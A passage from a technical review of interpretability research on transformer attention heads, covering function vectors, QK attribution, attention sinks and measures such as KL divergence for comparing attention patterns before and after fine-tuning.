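| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, but their output is closer to "give the opposite" than to any of those answers. The heads may be transforming the answers into a representation of the task, or they may be collecting one that earlier layers already wrote at those positions. Patching whole head outputs cannot separate these possibilities. Todd and colleagues say that the heads "transport" the task. They also found that the vector had much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that it triggers later computation instead of supplying the answer.

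In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) showed that the method also works on newer models, including both base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and OLMo-2. They also extracted function vectors from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". The 20 most effective heads for examples and the 20 most effective heads for instructions had only seven in common in the 3B Llama models and four in the 8B models. So which heads carry a task depends partly on how the user specifies it.

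Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, offer a way to separate the two sources of a function vector. They predict a head's output from its average behaviour towards the types of token in the text, then split the remainder into a part from unusual attention and a part from values that the context has altered. Heads with a large remainder yield function vectors about as effective as those found by patching. Values can thus contain context-specific information before a head moves them.

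### One function, several heads

All these tests treat the single head as the natural unit, but a function may be spread over several heads that each take part in other functions too. Researchers at Anthropic call this *attention superposition*.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for it in an 18-layer transformer. They trained a substitute for an attention layer with 100,000 features, each of which could move between positions using its own weighted mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the substitute needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often. This second finding is stronger evidence, because a more flexible substitute would be expected to fit better anyway. Some functions also seem to span layers.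 A sparse autoencoder trained jointly on the values of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. Jermyn and colleagues present all of this as preliminary.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) later found similar evidence with a different method. It split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into rank-one pieces, which were trained to add up to the original weights. Only a few pieces may matter for any given text, and it must be possible to remove the rest in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. The pieces in attention layers typically span several heads. One piece of the query weights responds to verbs such as "is", and together with a piece of the key weights it detects "it" followed by such a verb. The model is tiny by current standards, so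 the result shows that such a decomposition is possible but doesn't show how common this arrangement is in large models.

If functions are spread out like this, a head with a confusing attention pattern may contain parts of several simple operations. Classifying the head as copying or transforming information would then describe only the mixture, not the individual operations.

### Explaining the choice of source

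Another difficulty concerns *attribution graphs*, which Anthropic's researchers use to trace how a model reaches an answer. The nodes are features, and each edge measures how much one feature contributes to another. To keep these contributions linear, the method treats the attention patterns as fixed. The graph can then follow information through a head, but it doesn't show why the head attended to the source of that information.

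*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) shows how much this can leave out. In its example, Claude Haiku 3.5 answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The original graph has a strong edge from the "B" in the list to the "B" in the answer. This edge shows that the model attended to B, but not how it identified B as the option to attend to.

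Their response is *QK attribution*, the same kind of breakdown that HeadVis displays. If the residual streams at the query position $i$ and the key position $j$ are sums of features $f_a$ and $f_b$ with strengths $\alpha_a$ and $\beta_b$, the attention score before scaling is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} \alpha_a \beta_b\; f_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, f_b \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

Each term measures how much one pair of features increases or decreases attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculate a *head loading* for each edge, which is one head's contribution to that edge. The head loading multiplies the attention weight by the OV circuit's effect on the source feature, so it connects why the head attends with how the model uses that attention.

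In the multiple-choice example, the important feature on the key side is "correct answer". The team tested this by weakening the feature on option B and adding it to another option. The heads thus select an option using information about correctness that the model has already computed. The team could only partly trace how the model computed it, because much of the relevant input fell into the error terms.

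Another example meets the criterion for transformation. When the model completes the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", a limited group of heads connects features for "small" to features for "large". Features for "opposite" on the query side help make these heads attend. When the team suppressed them, the model produced French synonyms of "small" instead.

QK attribution explains attention scores, but the attention weight on a position also depends on the scores of all the other positions. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowers the scores of the others, and finding such effects still takes manual inspection. Interventions are also harder when a function is spread across many heads. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", a name it had read earlier, Kamath and colleagues had to alter the inputs to roughly 3% to 10% of all heads.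 When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many, probably because the remaining heads would otherwise have compensated.

### Is a fixed linear map still a relay?

A defender of the router view can accept all these cases. A head's OV circuit is the same linear map for every text, so it cannot switch from incrementing one number to doubling another. In Pythia-1.4B, the first MLP prepares the digit features before the successor head reads them, and in factual recall, early MLPs gather the attributes before heads extract them. On this view, the head applies a fixed transformation to what it moves, and the real computation is choosing which position to read from. Jermyn and colleagues say of multiple-choice questions that "all of the interesting logic is involved in this choice".

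The reply is right about how limited a single OV circuit is, but it abandons the claim that heads only copy. A successor head can write "Tuesday" even if the word isn't in the text. A translation table can also hold a lot of knowledge. A linear map of rank 128 can pair 128 independent inputs with any outputs, and more if some interference between them is acceptable. The reply places the computation in the QK circuit, but that circuit is also part of the head.

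Even when the source token is the same, the answer can depend on which heads attend to it and what their OV circuits write. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 whether a banana is yellow, or whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together and writes features for a plausible property. Another group attends from the colour to "banana" when they clash and writes features for a discordant statement. Changing "yellow" features to "red" ones in the queries of these heads moved attention from the first group to the second and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

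## How attention patterns are compared between two models

Fine-tuning can change where a head attends, what it writes, or both. Attention patterns show only the first, but researchers can record them from any open model. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) presents a visual tool that shows BERT, an early transformer, next to a fine-tuned version. When the task was to decide whether a sentence answers a question, the word "what" attended to the answer phrase in the fine-tuned model but not in the original. Researchers can compare patterns by eye one sentence at a time, but for a thousand heads and hundreds of texts they need a number for how much each head's pattern differs between the models.

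### The procedure

The usual comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version has six steps:

1. Convert each test text into tokens once, and feed the same tokens to both models.
2. Record the matrix of every head in both models after the softmax.
3. Pair each head of the base model with the head that has the same layer and index in the fine-tuned model.
4. For each pair, compute a distance between row $i$ of one matrix and row $i$ of the other.
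5. Average the distances over the rows of each text, then over the texts, to get one number per head.
6. Average over heads if a single number per layer or per model is enough.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, give a typical version. For head $h$ of layer $\ell$, they compute

$$\Delta A_{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{T_k} \sum_{i=1}^{T_k} \mathrm{KL}\left(A^{\mathrm{PT},k}_{\ell,h,i} \parallel A^{\mathrm{FT},k}_{\ell,h,i}\right)$$

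Here $n$ is the number of texts, $T_k$ is the number of tokens in text $k$, and PT and FT mark the pretrained and fine-tuned models. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, defined below. Li and colleagues then average over the heads of each layer. They applied this measure to four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, after fine-tuning all of each model's weights.

Both models have to read the same fixed text. If each model wrote its own answer, the answers would soon differ, and row 50 of the attention matrix would belong to a different token in each. If the models split words differently, comparing them also requires converting token patterns to word patterns. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, do this by adding up the attention that the pieces of a word receive and averaging the attention they give. They did this to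 compare models with human eye movements, but the same conversion works between two models.

Recording the matrices takes a lot of memory. For a text of 2,048 tokens, a model with 1,024 heads produces 4.3 billion weights, or 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. Computing the distances one layer at a time reduces the memory needed. Fast attention software doesn't store the matrices, so researchers have to switch to a slower "eager" mode to record them.

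### Why heads can be paired by index

A head's index within its layer is arbitrary. Each layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the weights of heads 3 and 7 in the same layer would not change the model's output. (In models where groups of heads share keys and values, the swap has to preserve the groups.) If two models start training from different random weights, heads with the same function may have different indices. Pairing heads by index could therefore show large differences between models that work in the same way.

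A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base, so each head has a counterpart at the same position in the base model. Two heads in a layer could still exchange functions during fine-tuning, and comparing counterparts would then show two large changes even though the layer as a whole did the same thing as before. Comparing each fine-tuned head with every base head in its layer shows whether its counterpart is still the closest match.

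For separately trained models, researchers can instead match heads by how similar their patterns are. Gao and colleagues also compared models of different depths, whose layers don't match. They averaged the heads in each layer and divided the layers into quarters. This avoids having to match individual heads or layers, but it loses information about single heads.

### Five measures

Let $p$ be a row of the base model's pattern and $q$ the same row in the fine-tuned model. Each has one entry for every token $j$ that the current token can attend to.

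*Cosine similarity* treats the rows as vectors and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{\sum_j p_j q_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}}$$

The cosine similarity between the two models' attention rows is 1 when the rows are identical and 0 when they have no attended token in common. The largest entries dominate it, so it can barely change even when the smaller ones are completely rearranged.

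*Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights, using the base model's attention as the weighting:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The KL divergence between two attention rows is 0 when the rows are identical and has no upper limit. Li and colleagues report averages for Llama-3.2-1B that start at about 7. If the logarithms are natural, an average of 7 would mean that the tokens the base model attends to keep, as a geometric average, about a thousandth of their weight after fine-tuning.

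KL divergence depends on which model comes first. Suppose a head moves from $(0.999, 0.001)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$, so that half its attention now goes to a token that used to get almost none. With the base model first, the divergence is 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With the fine-tuned model first, it is 2.76. Li and colleagues put the base model first, so their measure is more sensitive to lost sources than to new ones. KL divergence is also infinite if $q_j$ is zero where $p_j$ is not, which can happen when low-precision arithmetic rounds a tiny weight down. Software often adds a small constant to prevent this, but the constant affects the result. If the base weight is 0.1 and the fine-tuned weight is zero, changing the constant from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-10}$ adds 0.92 nats.

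*Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence* avoids both problems by comparing each row with their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel m)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, but it doesn't show whether the head gained or lost a source. Papers may use the name for a different formula, so the definition needs checking. The formula that Gao and colleagues label J-S divergence is half the sum of the two KL divergences, which has no upper limit. It also adds up the rows instead of averaging them, so longer sentences get higher values.

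*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j - q_j|$. It is the easiest measure to interpret because it equals the share of attention that moved from some tokens to others. However, it treats an increase from 0 to 0.02 the same as one from 0.50 to 0.52, though only the first adds a new source.

The *entropy difference* compares how spread out the rows are. The entropy of a row is $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, which is near zero when one token gets almost all the attention. The difference $H(q) - H(p)$ shows whether fine-tuning made the head more or less focused. It is zero if the head moves all its attention from one token to another, because entropy doesn't depend on which token gets the attention.

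None of these measures accounts for distance in the text. Moving attention to the neighbouring word counts the same as moving it to a different paragraph.

### How a sink hides a change

An attention sink can make two rows look nearly identical even when the rest of their attention differs substantially. Suppose a token can attend to a sink and to two ordinary tokens, A and B. The base row is $(0.96, 0.03, 0.01)$ and the fine-tuned row is $(0.96, 0.01, 0.03)$. The head gave A three times as much weight as B before fine-tuning, and the ratio is reversed afterward. Removing the sink and rescaling each row to sum to 1 gives $(0.75, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, 0.75)$.

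| Measure | Whole rows | Without the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.9996 | 0.60 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.022 | 0.55 |
| JS divergence (nats) | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| Total variation | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Entropy difference | 0 | 0 |

Neither column is the correct one in general. The whole-row values hide the reversal, but the rescaled values hide the fact that only 2% of the head's attention moved, which may have had little effect on its output. KL divergence can be split so that both facts are visible. If $s$ and $t$ are the sink's shares in the base and fine-tuned rows, and $\tilde p$ and $\tilde q$ are the rescaled rows without it, then

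$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \left[s \ln\frac{s}{t} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-t}\right] + (1-s)\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \parallel \tilde q)$$

The term in brackets measures the change in the sink's share, which is zero here. The last term is $0.04 \times 0.55 = 0.022$. Reporting $s$, $t$ and the rescaled divergence separately shows whether a head changed how much it attends to the sink, how it divides attention among the other tokens, or both.

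How much this matters depends on how large sinks are. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured attention to the first token only. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) used a broader definition that also includes newlines, the first 64 positions and any token that receives more than 5% of all attention in the text. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) let the first token read the whole prompt at one layer. This reduced the attention that token received in Qwen3-VL-8B by 52 percentage points, so its normal share must be at least 52%.

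| Model | Source | Share of attention on sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen team's baseline model | Qiu and colleagues | 46.7% (83% in layer 21) |
| The same design with gated attention | Qiu and colleagues | 4.8% |
| GPT-2 Small, layers 4–11 | Ran-Milo and colleagues | 56.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Oskin | 59.8% (84% in layer 2) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Zhu and colleagues | at least 52% |

Sinks take around half of all attention in several standard models, though far less in the gated one. The 96% sink in the example is an extreme case. In Mistral-7B, the median head gives at least 90% of its attention to sinks for only 3.8% of tokens, though a quarter of heads do so for at least 22.6% of tokens. With a 60% sink and the same reversal between A and B, the whole-row cosine similarity is 0.91 and the KL divergence is 0.22. KL divergence captures much more of the change than it does with the 96% sink, but a cosine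 similarity of 0.91 could still be mistaken for a minor change.

To remove sinks, researchers must first decide which tokens are sinks. *Surgery* (2026) notes that a sink can be at any position and that its strength varies greatly between heads of Llama3-8B-Instruct. Researchers should remove the same tokens from both models, because otherwise the rescaled rows cover different parts of the text. Some newer models also have a learned sink that is not a token, so the weights on the real tokens sum to less than 1. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test in which such a sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others.

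The first few rows also lower the average distance between models and raise the measured size of the sink. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is identical in any two models and adds a distance of zero. The next few tokens have only a few positions to attend to. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* leaves out the first row when measuring sinks, and Ran-Milo and colleagues use only the second half of each text.

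### Choosing the text

Many models expect a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, measured the share of heads that give the first position more than 0.3 of their attention, using texts of up to 64 tokens. Removing the BOS token reduced this share from 93.7% to 89.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 87.5% to 1.9% in Mistral-7B-v0.3. If a script adds the token for one Mistral model and omits it for the other, the comparison will show a large change that fine-tuning did not cause.

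Sinks also depend on the rest of the text. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), no head in any of five models passed the 0.3 threshold when the input was a single repeated token. Inserting one different token raised the share of heads that passed to between 69% and 80% in Llama-3.2-3B. Artificial test sequences may therefore be a poor guide to how heads behave on ordinary text.

It is harder to decide whether to use a *chat template*, the fixed set of markers for where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The base model may never have been trained on these markers, so a comparison that includes them partly measures its unfamiliarity with the format. The markers can also act as attention sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) gives an example in which two chat template tokens are sinks alongside the BOS token, and reports that such secondary sinks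 are absent or very weak in small base models.

Plain text avoids this problem, but a chat model rarely receives text without its template, and some of what it learned may not show up in plain text. It is safest to run both versions and report them separately. With the template, researchers can compare only the attention among tokens of the user's text, after rescaling the rows. This removes the template's markers from the comparison, though they can still affect it indirectly through the residual stream.

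Another solution is to measure how much each model's attention changes when the prompt changes. Gao and colleagues put "Please translate this sentence into German:" or a request to paraphrase before ordinary sentences, and compared attention within each sentence with and without the request. Because any prefix can change attention, they also tested five random words in place of the request. In the deeper layers, the requests changed attention more in the instruction-tuned models Alpaca and Vicuna than in LLaMA, their base model, and the random words did not produce this difference. Because each model is first compared with itself, general differences between the models affect the results less.

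### Averages that hide a changed head

In the persuasion experiments, one of Llama-3 8B's 1,024 heads had by far the largest effect on the answer. Suppose fine-tuning changed only that head, with a KL divergence of 0.55. The average for its layer of 32 heads would be 0.017, and the average for the whole model would be 0.0005. If the change occurred only at the final token of a 200-token prompt, averaging over rows would make all three numbers 200 times smaller.

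Fine-tuning can affect some attention heads much more than others. *Self-Improving is Often Sudden* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that clearly lowered attention to the first token in only two heads, 0 and 8, in one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The other heads in that layer changed slightly or hardly at all.

An average across heads can also be far from the value for most individual heads. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) found that most heads in the BLOOM models give the first token either almost none of their attention or more than 80% of it, so a mean of 40% would describe few of them.

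Gao and colleagues average the patterns of all heads in a layer before computing the distance, which can hide changes in individual heads. If one head moves some attention from token A to token B and another moves the same amount from B to A, the average pattern stays the same and the distance is zero. For KL divergence, JS divergence and total variation, averaging the patterns first never gives a larger result than averaging the distances, and it usually gives a smaller one. It is better to compute the distance for each head, then report the full distribution or at least the largest values. For tasks with a short answer, it is also better to report the result for the final prompt token's row separately.

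### Finding a reference value

None of these measures has a natural threshold for a large change. A KL divergence of 0.1 could result from fine-tuning on a particular task, or any further training could produce it. Comparing layers within one model doesn't require a threshold, but claiming that fine-tuning changed attention "a little" or "a lot" does.

Gao and colleagues used the distance between two versions of Vicuna 13B as a reference. The two versions were trained on the same data, with small differences in text separators and in how the loss was computed. They called a change relatively large if it exceeded this distance. This reference is better than none, but it relies on one pair of models, and they also applied it to 7B models.

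A more direct baseline is to repeat the same fine-tuning with a different random seed, which changes the order of the training examples and, with LoRA, the initial values of the added weights. The distance between the two fine-tuned models then shows how much of the change is due to chance. Suppose each run adds the same shift to the attention rows, plus a random part that is independent between runs and averages to zero. If $D^2$ is the mean squared Euclidean distance between rows, the share of the squared change that both runs have in common is

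$$1 - \frac{D^2(\text{fine-tune 1}, \text{fine-tune 2})}{2\,D^2(\text{base}, \text{fine-tune})}$$

If the squared distance is 0.10 from the base to each fine-tuned model and 0.04 between the two fine-tuned models, the shared part is 80%. With no shared part, the squared distance between the two fine-tuned models would be twice the squared distance from the base to each.

Even if a change appears in two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, it may not come from the task itself. To check, researchers can fine-tune a third copy of the model for the same number of steps on unrelated text, or on the same questions with shuffled answers, and measure how much its attention patterns change.

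## How much fine-tuning changes attention patterns

Published results differ on how much fine-tuning changes attention patterns. Several studies find little change, while one reports differences so large that the fine-tuned model would have to put almost none of its attention where its base model did. The studies used different models, training methods and measures, and some compared two fine-tuned models instead of a base model and its fine-tuned version.

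### BERT before and after fine-tuning

The earliest measurements come from BERT, which has no causal mask, so its tokens can also attend to later tokens. A fine-tuned BERT classifies a text using the final vector of a special classification token at the start.

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a BERT model with 12 layers and 144 heads on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They flattened each head's attention patterns from before and after fine-tuning into two vectors, computed the cosine similarity between them, and averaged it over up to 1,000 texts per task. The last two layers changed most on every task except one, which uses pairs of questions from Quora.

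The similarities can't establish Kovaleva and colleagues' conclusion that these two layers encode the task-specific features behind the average performance gain of 35.9 points. Before fine-tuning, BERT scored between 49% and 53% on three tasks with two possible answers, which is about chance, so training the classifier alone may account for much of the gain. The classifier also reads only one position, so in a text of 30 tokens, 29 of the 30 rows in each last-layer pattern have no effect on the answer. The large changes in that layer may be mostly in those rows.

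Cosine similarity probably also missed some changes, because it mostly reflects the large attention weights on the classification token and the separator between sentences. Fine-tuning made some heads attend more to nouns and direct objects on three tasks, and to negation words on another, but the weights on these words were negligible by comparison.

The visual tool built by DeRose and colleagues can show such changes. It starts at the classification token and works back through the layers, drawing every link whose weight exceeds a threshold chosen by the user. In one example, the task was to decide whether one sentence about Doha follows from another. The fine-tuned BERT model attended to the key phrase "capital city", and the pretrained model did not. On this task, DeRose and colleagues found that the pretrained model tended to attend to nouns, and the fine-tuned model to prepositions,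 verbs and possessive phrases. Kovaleva and colleagues had found heads that attended more to nouns after fine-tuning on the same task. Both findings can be true, since they may describe different heads, but a handful of examples can't show which change is more common. A link that appears in only one model may also be only slightly stronger there, just enough to cross the threshold.

### Chat models and their base models

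Gao and colleagues compared the pretrained LLaMA models with two instruction-tuned descendants. Alpaca was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, and Vicuna on 70,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT. The test texts were about 150 sentences of roughly ten words each, from five English science articles.

The four comparisons paired LLaMA with Alpaca and Vicuna, each at 7B and 13B parameters. Only Vicuna 13B differed from LLaMA by more than the reference value, which was the distance between two versions of Vicuna. The result was the same when a request preceded each sentence. By contrast, the difference between the 7B and 13B models exceeded the reference value for LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna.

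Averaging the heads of each layer before comparing them might explain the small distances. Attention sinks on the start token cannot explain them, because Gao and colleagues removed that token and rescaled the rows.

A second measurement suggests that the changes were small but widespread. Gao and colleagues tested how well each layer's attention predicts the eye movements of people reading the same sentences. Alpaca 13B's match with native English speakers was significantly worse than LLaMA's in 16 layers and better in only four, but the best layer's score fell only from 55.7% to 55.1%. In their deeper layers, the tuned models also relied slightly more on the simple patterns of attending to the first, previous or current word.

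Other researchers have asked whether individual heads keep their roles. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by copying from it. A head gets credit for a token if its highest attention weight falls on that token in the hidden sentence while the model is generating the same token. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies in this way and $k$ is the hidden sentence, then

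$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

The team averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and called heads that scored above 0.1 *retrieval heads*. Only 3% to 6% of heads did. Masking the top 50 or so heads brought every model's score on the test below 50.

The retrieval scores of base models and their variants correlated above 0.8. The variants included chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-14B, made with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and versions of Llama-2-7B and Yi-6B trained further on long texts. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute the low correlation to different pretraining, but separately trained models could also have equivalent heads at different indices.

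The high correlation within families is good evidence that chat models keep using the same retrieval heads as their base models. It is much weaker evidence about whole attention patterns, because the score depends only on which token a head attends to most when the model is copying. Between 45% and 73% of heads also score zero, so a few strong heads largely determine the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained.

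### The largest reported changes

Li and colleagues report by far the largest differences. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets:

- Yelp and SST-2, for classifying reviews as positive or negative
- SQuAD and CoQA, for answering questions about a passage
- KDE4 and Tatoeba, for translating English into French

Each model was fine-tuned on between 9,900 and 36,000 examples. The average KL divergence per layer was roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues conclude that smaller models change more.

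An average of 7 to 10 is surprisingly large. To see why, suppose fine-tuning destroyed every pattern, so that each token spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. In row $i$, each of the $i$ visible tokens would get a weight of $1/i$, and the divergence from the base row $p$ would be $\ln i - H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the base row. This can never exceed $\ln i$. For a text of $T$ tokens, the average therefore cannot exceed

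$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln i = \frac{\ln (T!)}{T}$$

| Length of text | Maximum with natural logarithms | Maximum with base-2 logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 2.97 | 4.28 |
| 256 tokens | 4.56 | 6.58 |
| 1,024 tokens | 5.94 | 8.56 |

Li and colleagues limited training texts for Llama-3.2-1B to 256 tokens for translation, 512 for reviews and 1,024 for questions. If the test texts had similar lengths and the logarithms are natural, the reported averages are larger than perfectly even attention could produce, so the fine-tuned heads would have to avoid the tokens the base model attended to. With base-2 logarithms, which the paper uses for a different measure, this would still be true for translation and for short reviews.

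Such values are possible if attention sinks move. If a head gives the first token 90% of its attention before fine-tuning and 0.01% afterward, this change alone contributes about 8 nats. But for the average to reach 7, similar changes would have to occur in most heads and on most rows, which would be drastic for a few thousand training steps at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

The calculation could also inflate the numbers. The paper does not state how it handles zeros. Suppose a third of the base model's attention falls on positions where the fine-tuned weight is exactly zero, for example because the two runs treat padding differently. If the software replaces those zeros with $10^{-10}$, the KL divergence is about 7 nats even if the rest of the pattern keeps its proportions. Summing the divergence over rows instead of averaging it would also give a large number, since 0.15 nats per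 row becomes 7.5 over 50 rows.

Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with a near-total change. Li and colleagues looked for induction heads using random tokens repeated twice, and measured how much attention each head gave to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. They counted between 57 and 64 induction heads in Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the dataset, out of 512 heads in total. Their selection rule means that each of these heads gave that token more than 10% of its attention on average. If fine-tuning had replaced most of the model's attention patterns, such a stable count across six datasets would be surprising. In Llama-2-7B, where attention supposedly changed much less, the count ranged from 15 after SQuAD to 61 after CoQA. (The rule looks for a bend in the ranked scores, so a small change in scores could move the cut-off a long way.)

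I'd treat the Llama-3.2-1B values as an unconfirmed report of a large change, and would not rely on their size until someone reproduces them with sinks and zeros reported separately.

The paper's main question is whether the layers that change most are also the most important. Li and colleagues estimated importance with *edge attribution patching*, which approximates how much the output would change if one connection between two components carried information from a corrupted input. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and added up the scores in each layer. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, whereas attention changes were spread more evenly. The layers with the largest attention changes were not necessarily the most important.

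In a direct test of the selected connections, patching them lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The method therefore identifies important connections, though patching random ones also lowered performance a lot.

Li and colleagues describe the relation between attention change and importance as weak but give no correlation coefficient. Their importance scores include MLPs, while their attention measure averages over every head in a layer. A single important head could therefore change a great deal without producing a clear relation between the two layer-level measures. The result is a good reason not to assume that the layer whose attention changes most is the most important, but it doesn't show that changes in attention are unimportant.

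### Comparing two fine-tuned models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares two fine-tuned copies of the same base model, one trained on clean data and the other on data containing errors, and reports very small differences in attention between them. It does not compare base models with fine-tuned ones.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B for review classification, question answering and translation. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples with wrong answers, typing errors in the input, or grammatical errors. They then measured the KL divergence between the two models' attention rows and the rank correlation of the weights on the most-attended tokens. Wrong answers generally changed attention most, but they describe the changes as very small overall for every model and task.

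The models could still behave very differently. With 40% of the labels wrong, Qwen2's accuracy on reviews fell from 94.4% to 57.7%. The hidden states of the clean and noisy models also diverged much more than those of two clean models trained with different random seeds. The researchers did not run the same seed comparison for attention, so it's unclear how much of the small change in attention is due to the wrong labels.

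These results don't show how far either model moved from its base, because both could have changed their attention substantially in the same way and remained close to each other.

*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) leaves the same question open. It compares several BERT models with one another, before and after fine-tuning. Distances between their hidden states reached 0.12 after fine-tuning, twice the maximum before it, while distances between their "attention weights" mostly stayed between 0.0002 and 0.0004. The two sets of distances are on different scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable. The paper also describes the attention weights as weight matrices in the attention layers, which could mean learned parameters instead of attention patterns.

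### Why the results disagree

| Source | Models compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | BERT before and after fine-tuning | Cosine similarity per head | Largest change usually in the last two layers |
| Gao and colleagues | LLaMA with Alpaca and Vicuna | Symmetric KL after averaging heads | Only Vicuna 13B above the reference |
| Wu and colleagues | Base models with chat and long-context versions | Correlation of retrieval scores | Above 0.8 |
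| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B before and after fine-tuning | KL per head, averaged by layer | About 7 to 10 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7B before and after fine-tuning | KL per head, averaged by layer | About 0 to 1 |
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | Clean and noisy fine-tunes of the same base | KL per head, averaged by layer | Very small |

**Model size.** The contrast between the two Llama models fits the idea that smaller models change more, but the models also differ in pretraining and in how Li and colleagues fine-tuned them. On SST-2, they trained the 1B model on each example three times in batches of 32, and the 7B model twice in batches of 16. The larger model received more updates (about 1,900, against 1,400) but processed fewer examples overall, counting repeats. Gao and colleagues found the opposite for Vicuna, where only the larger model exceeded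 the reference, but neither study isolates the effect of size.

Full fine-tuning does not always change attention patterns greatly, and LoRA can change them noticeably. Li and colleagues also updated every weight in Llama-2-7B, without causing a large change. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined how a model relates documents to search queries. After LoRA fine-tuning, attention between query and document increased in layers 8 to 22. Attention to rare terms rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell in layers 20 to 32, while attention to exact word matches generally fell from layer 11 on, except in the last layer.

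The low rank of a LoRA update limits how many directions it can change, but not how far. The noise experiments used LoRA with ranks from 16 to 128 on Llama-2-7B, whose heads have 128-dimensional queries. At rank 128, LoRA could give any single head the same query weights as full fine-tuning, though all heads in a layer would have to share the same 128 input directions. Testing whether the choice of method affects attention patterns in practice would require training the same model on the same data both ways and comparing the patterns. The noise study trained GPT-2 both ways but reports only accuracy, which was 75.5% with full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA when 40% of the labels were wrong.

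Fine-tuning may change attention more when the new task uses a token for a different purpose, and the change can depend on how long training lasts. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) describes using LoRA to make Llama-3.2-1B summarise a text's meaning in the final token's vector. On the sentence "a man is driving a car", about 100 training steps moved the final token's attention from the prompt to "man", "driving" and "car". After thousands more steps, attention became more even across the text and embedding quality fell. Comparing only the base model with the last checkpoint would miss this reversal. The paper mainly illustrates the pattern with this one sentence, though the researchers also checked others.

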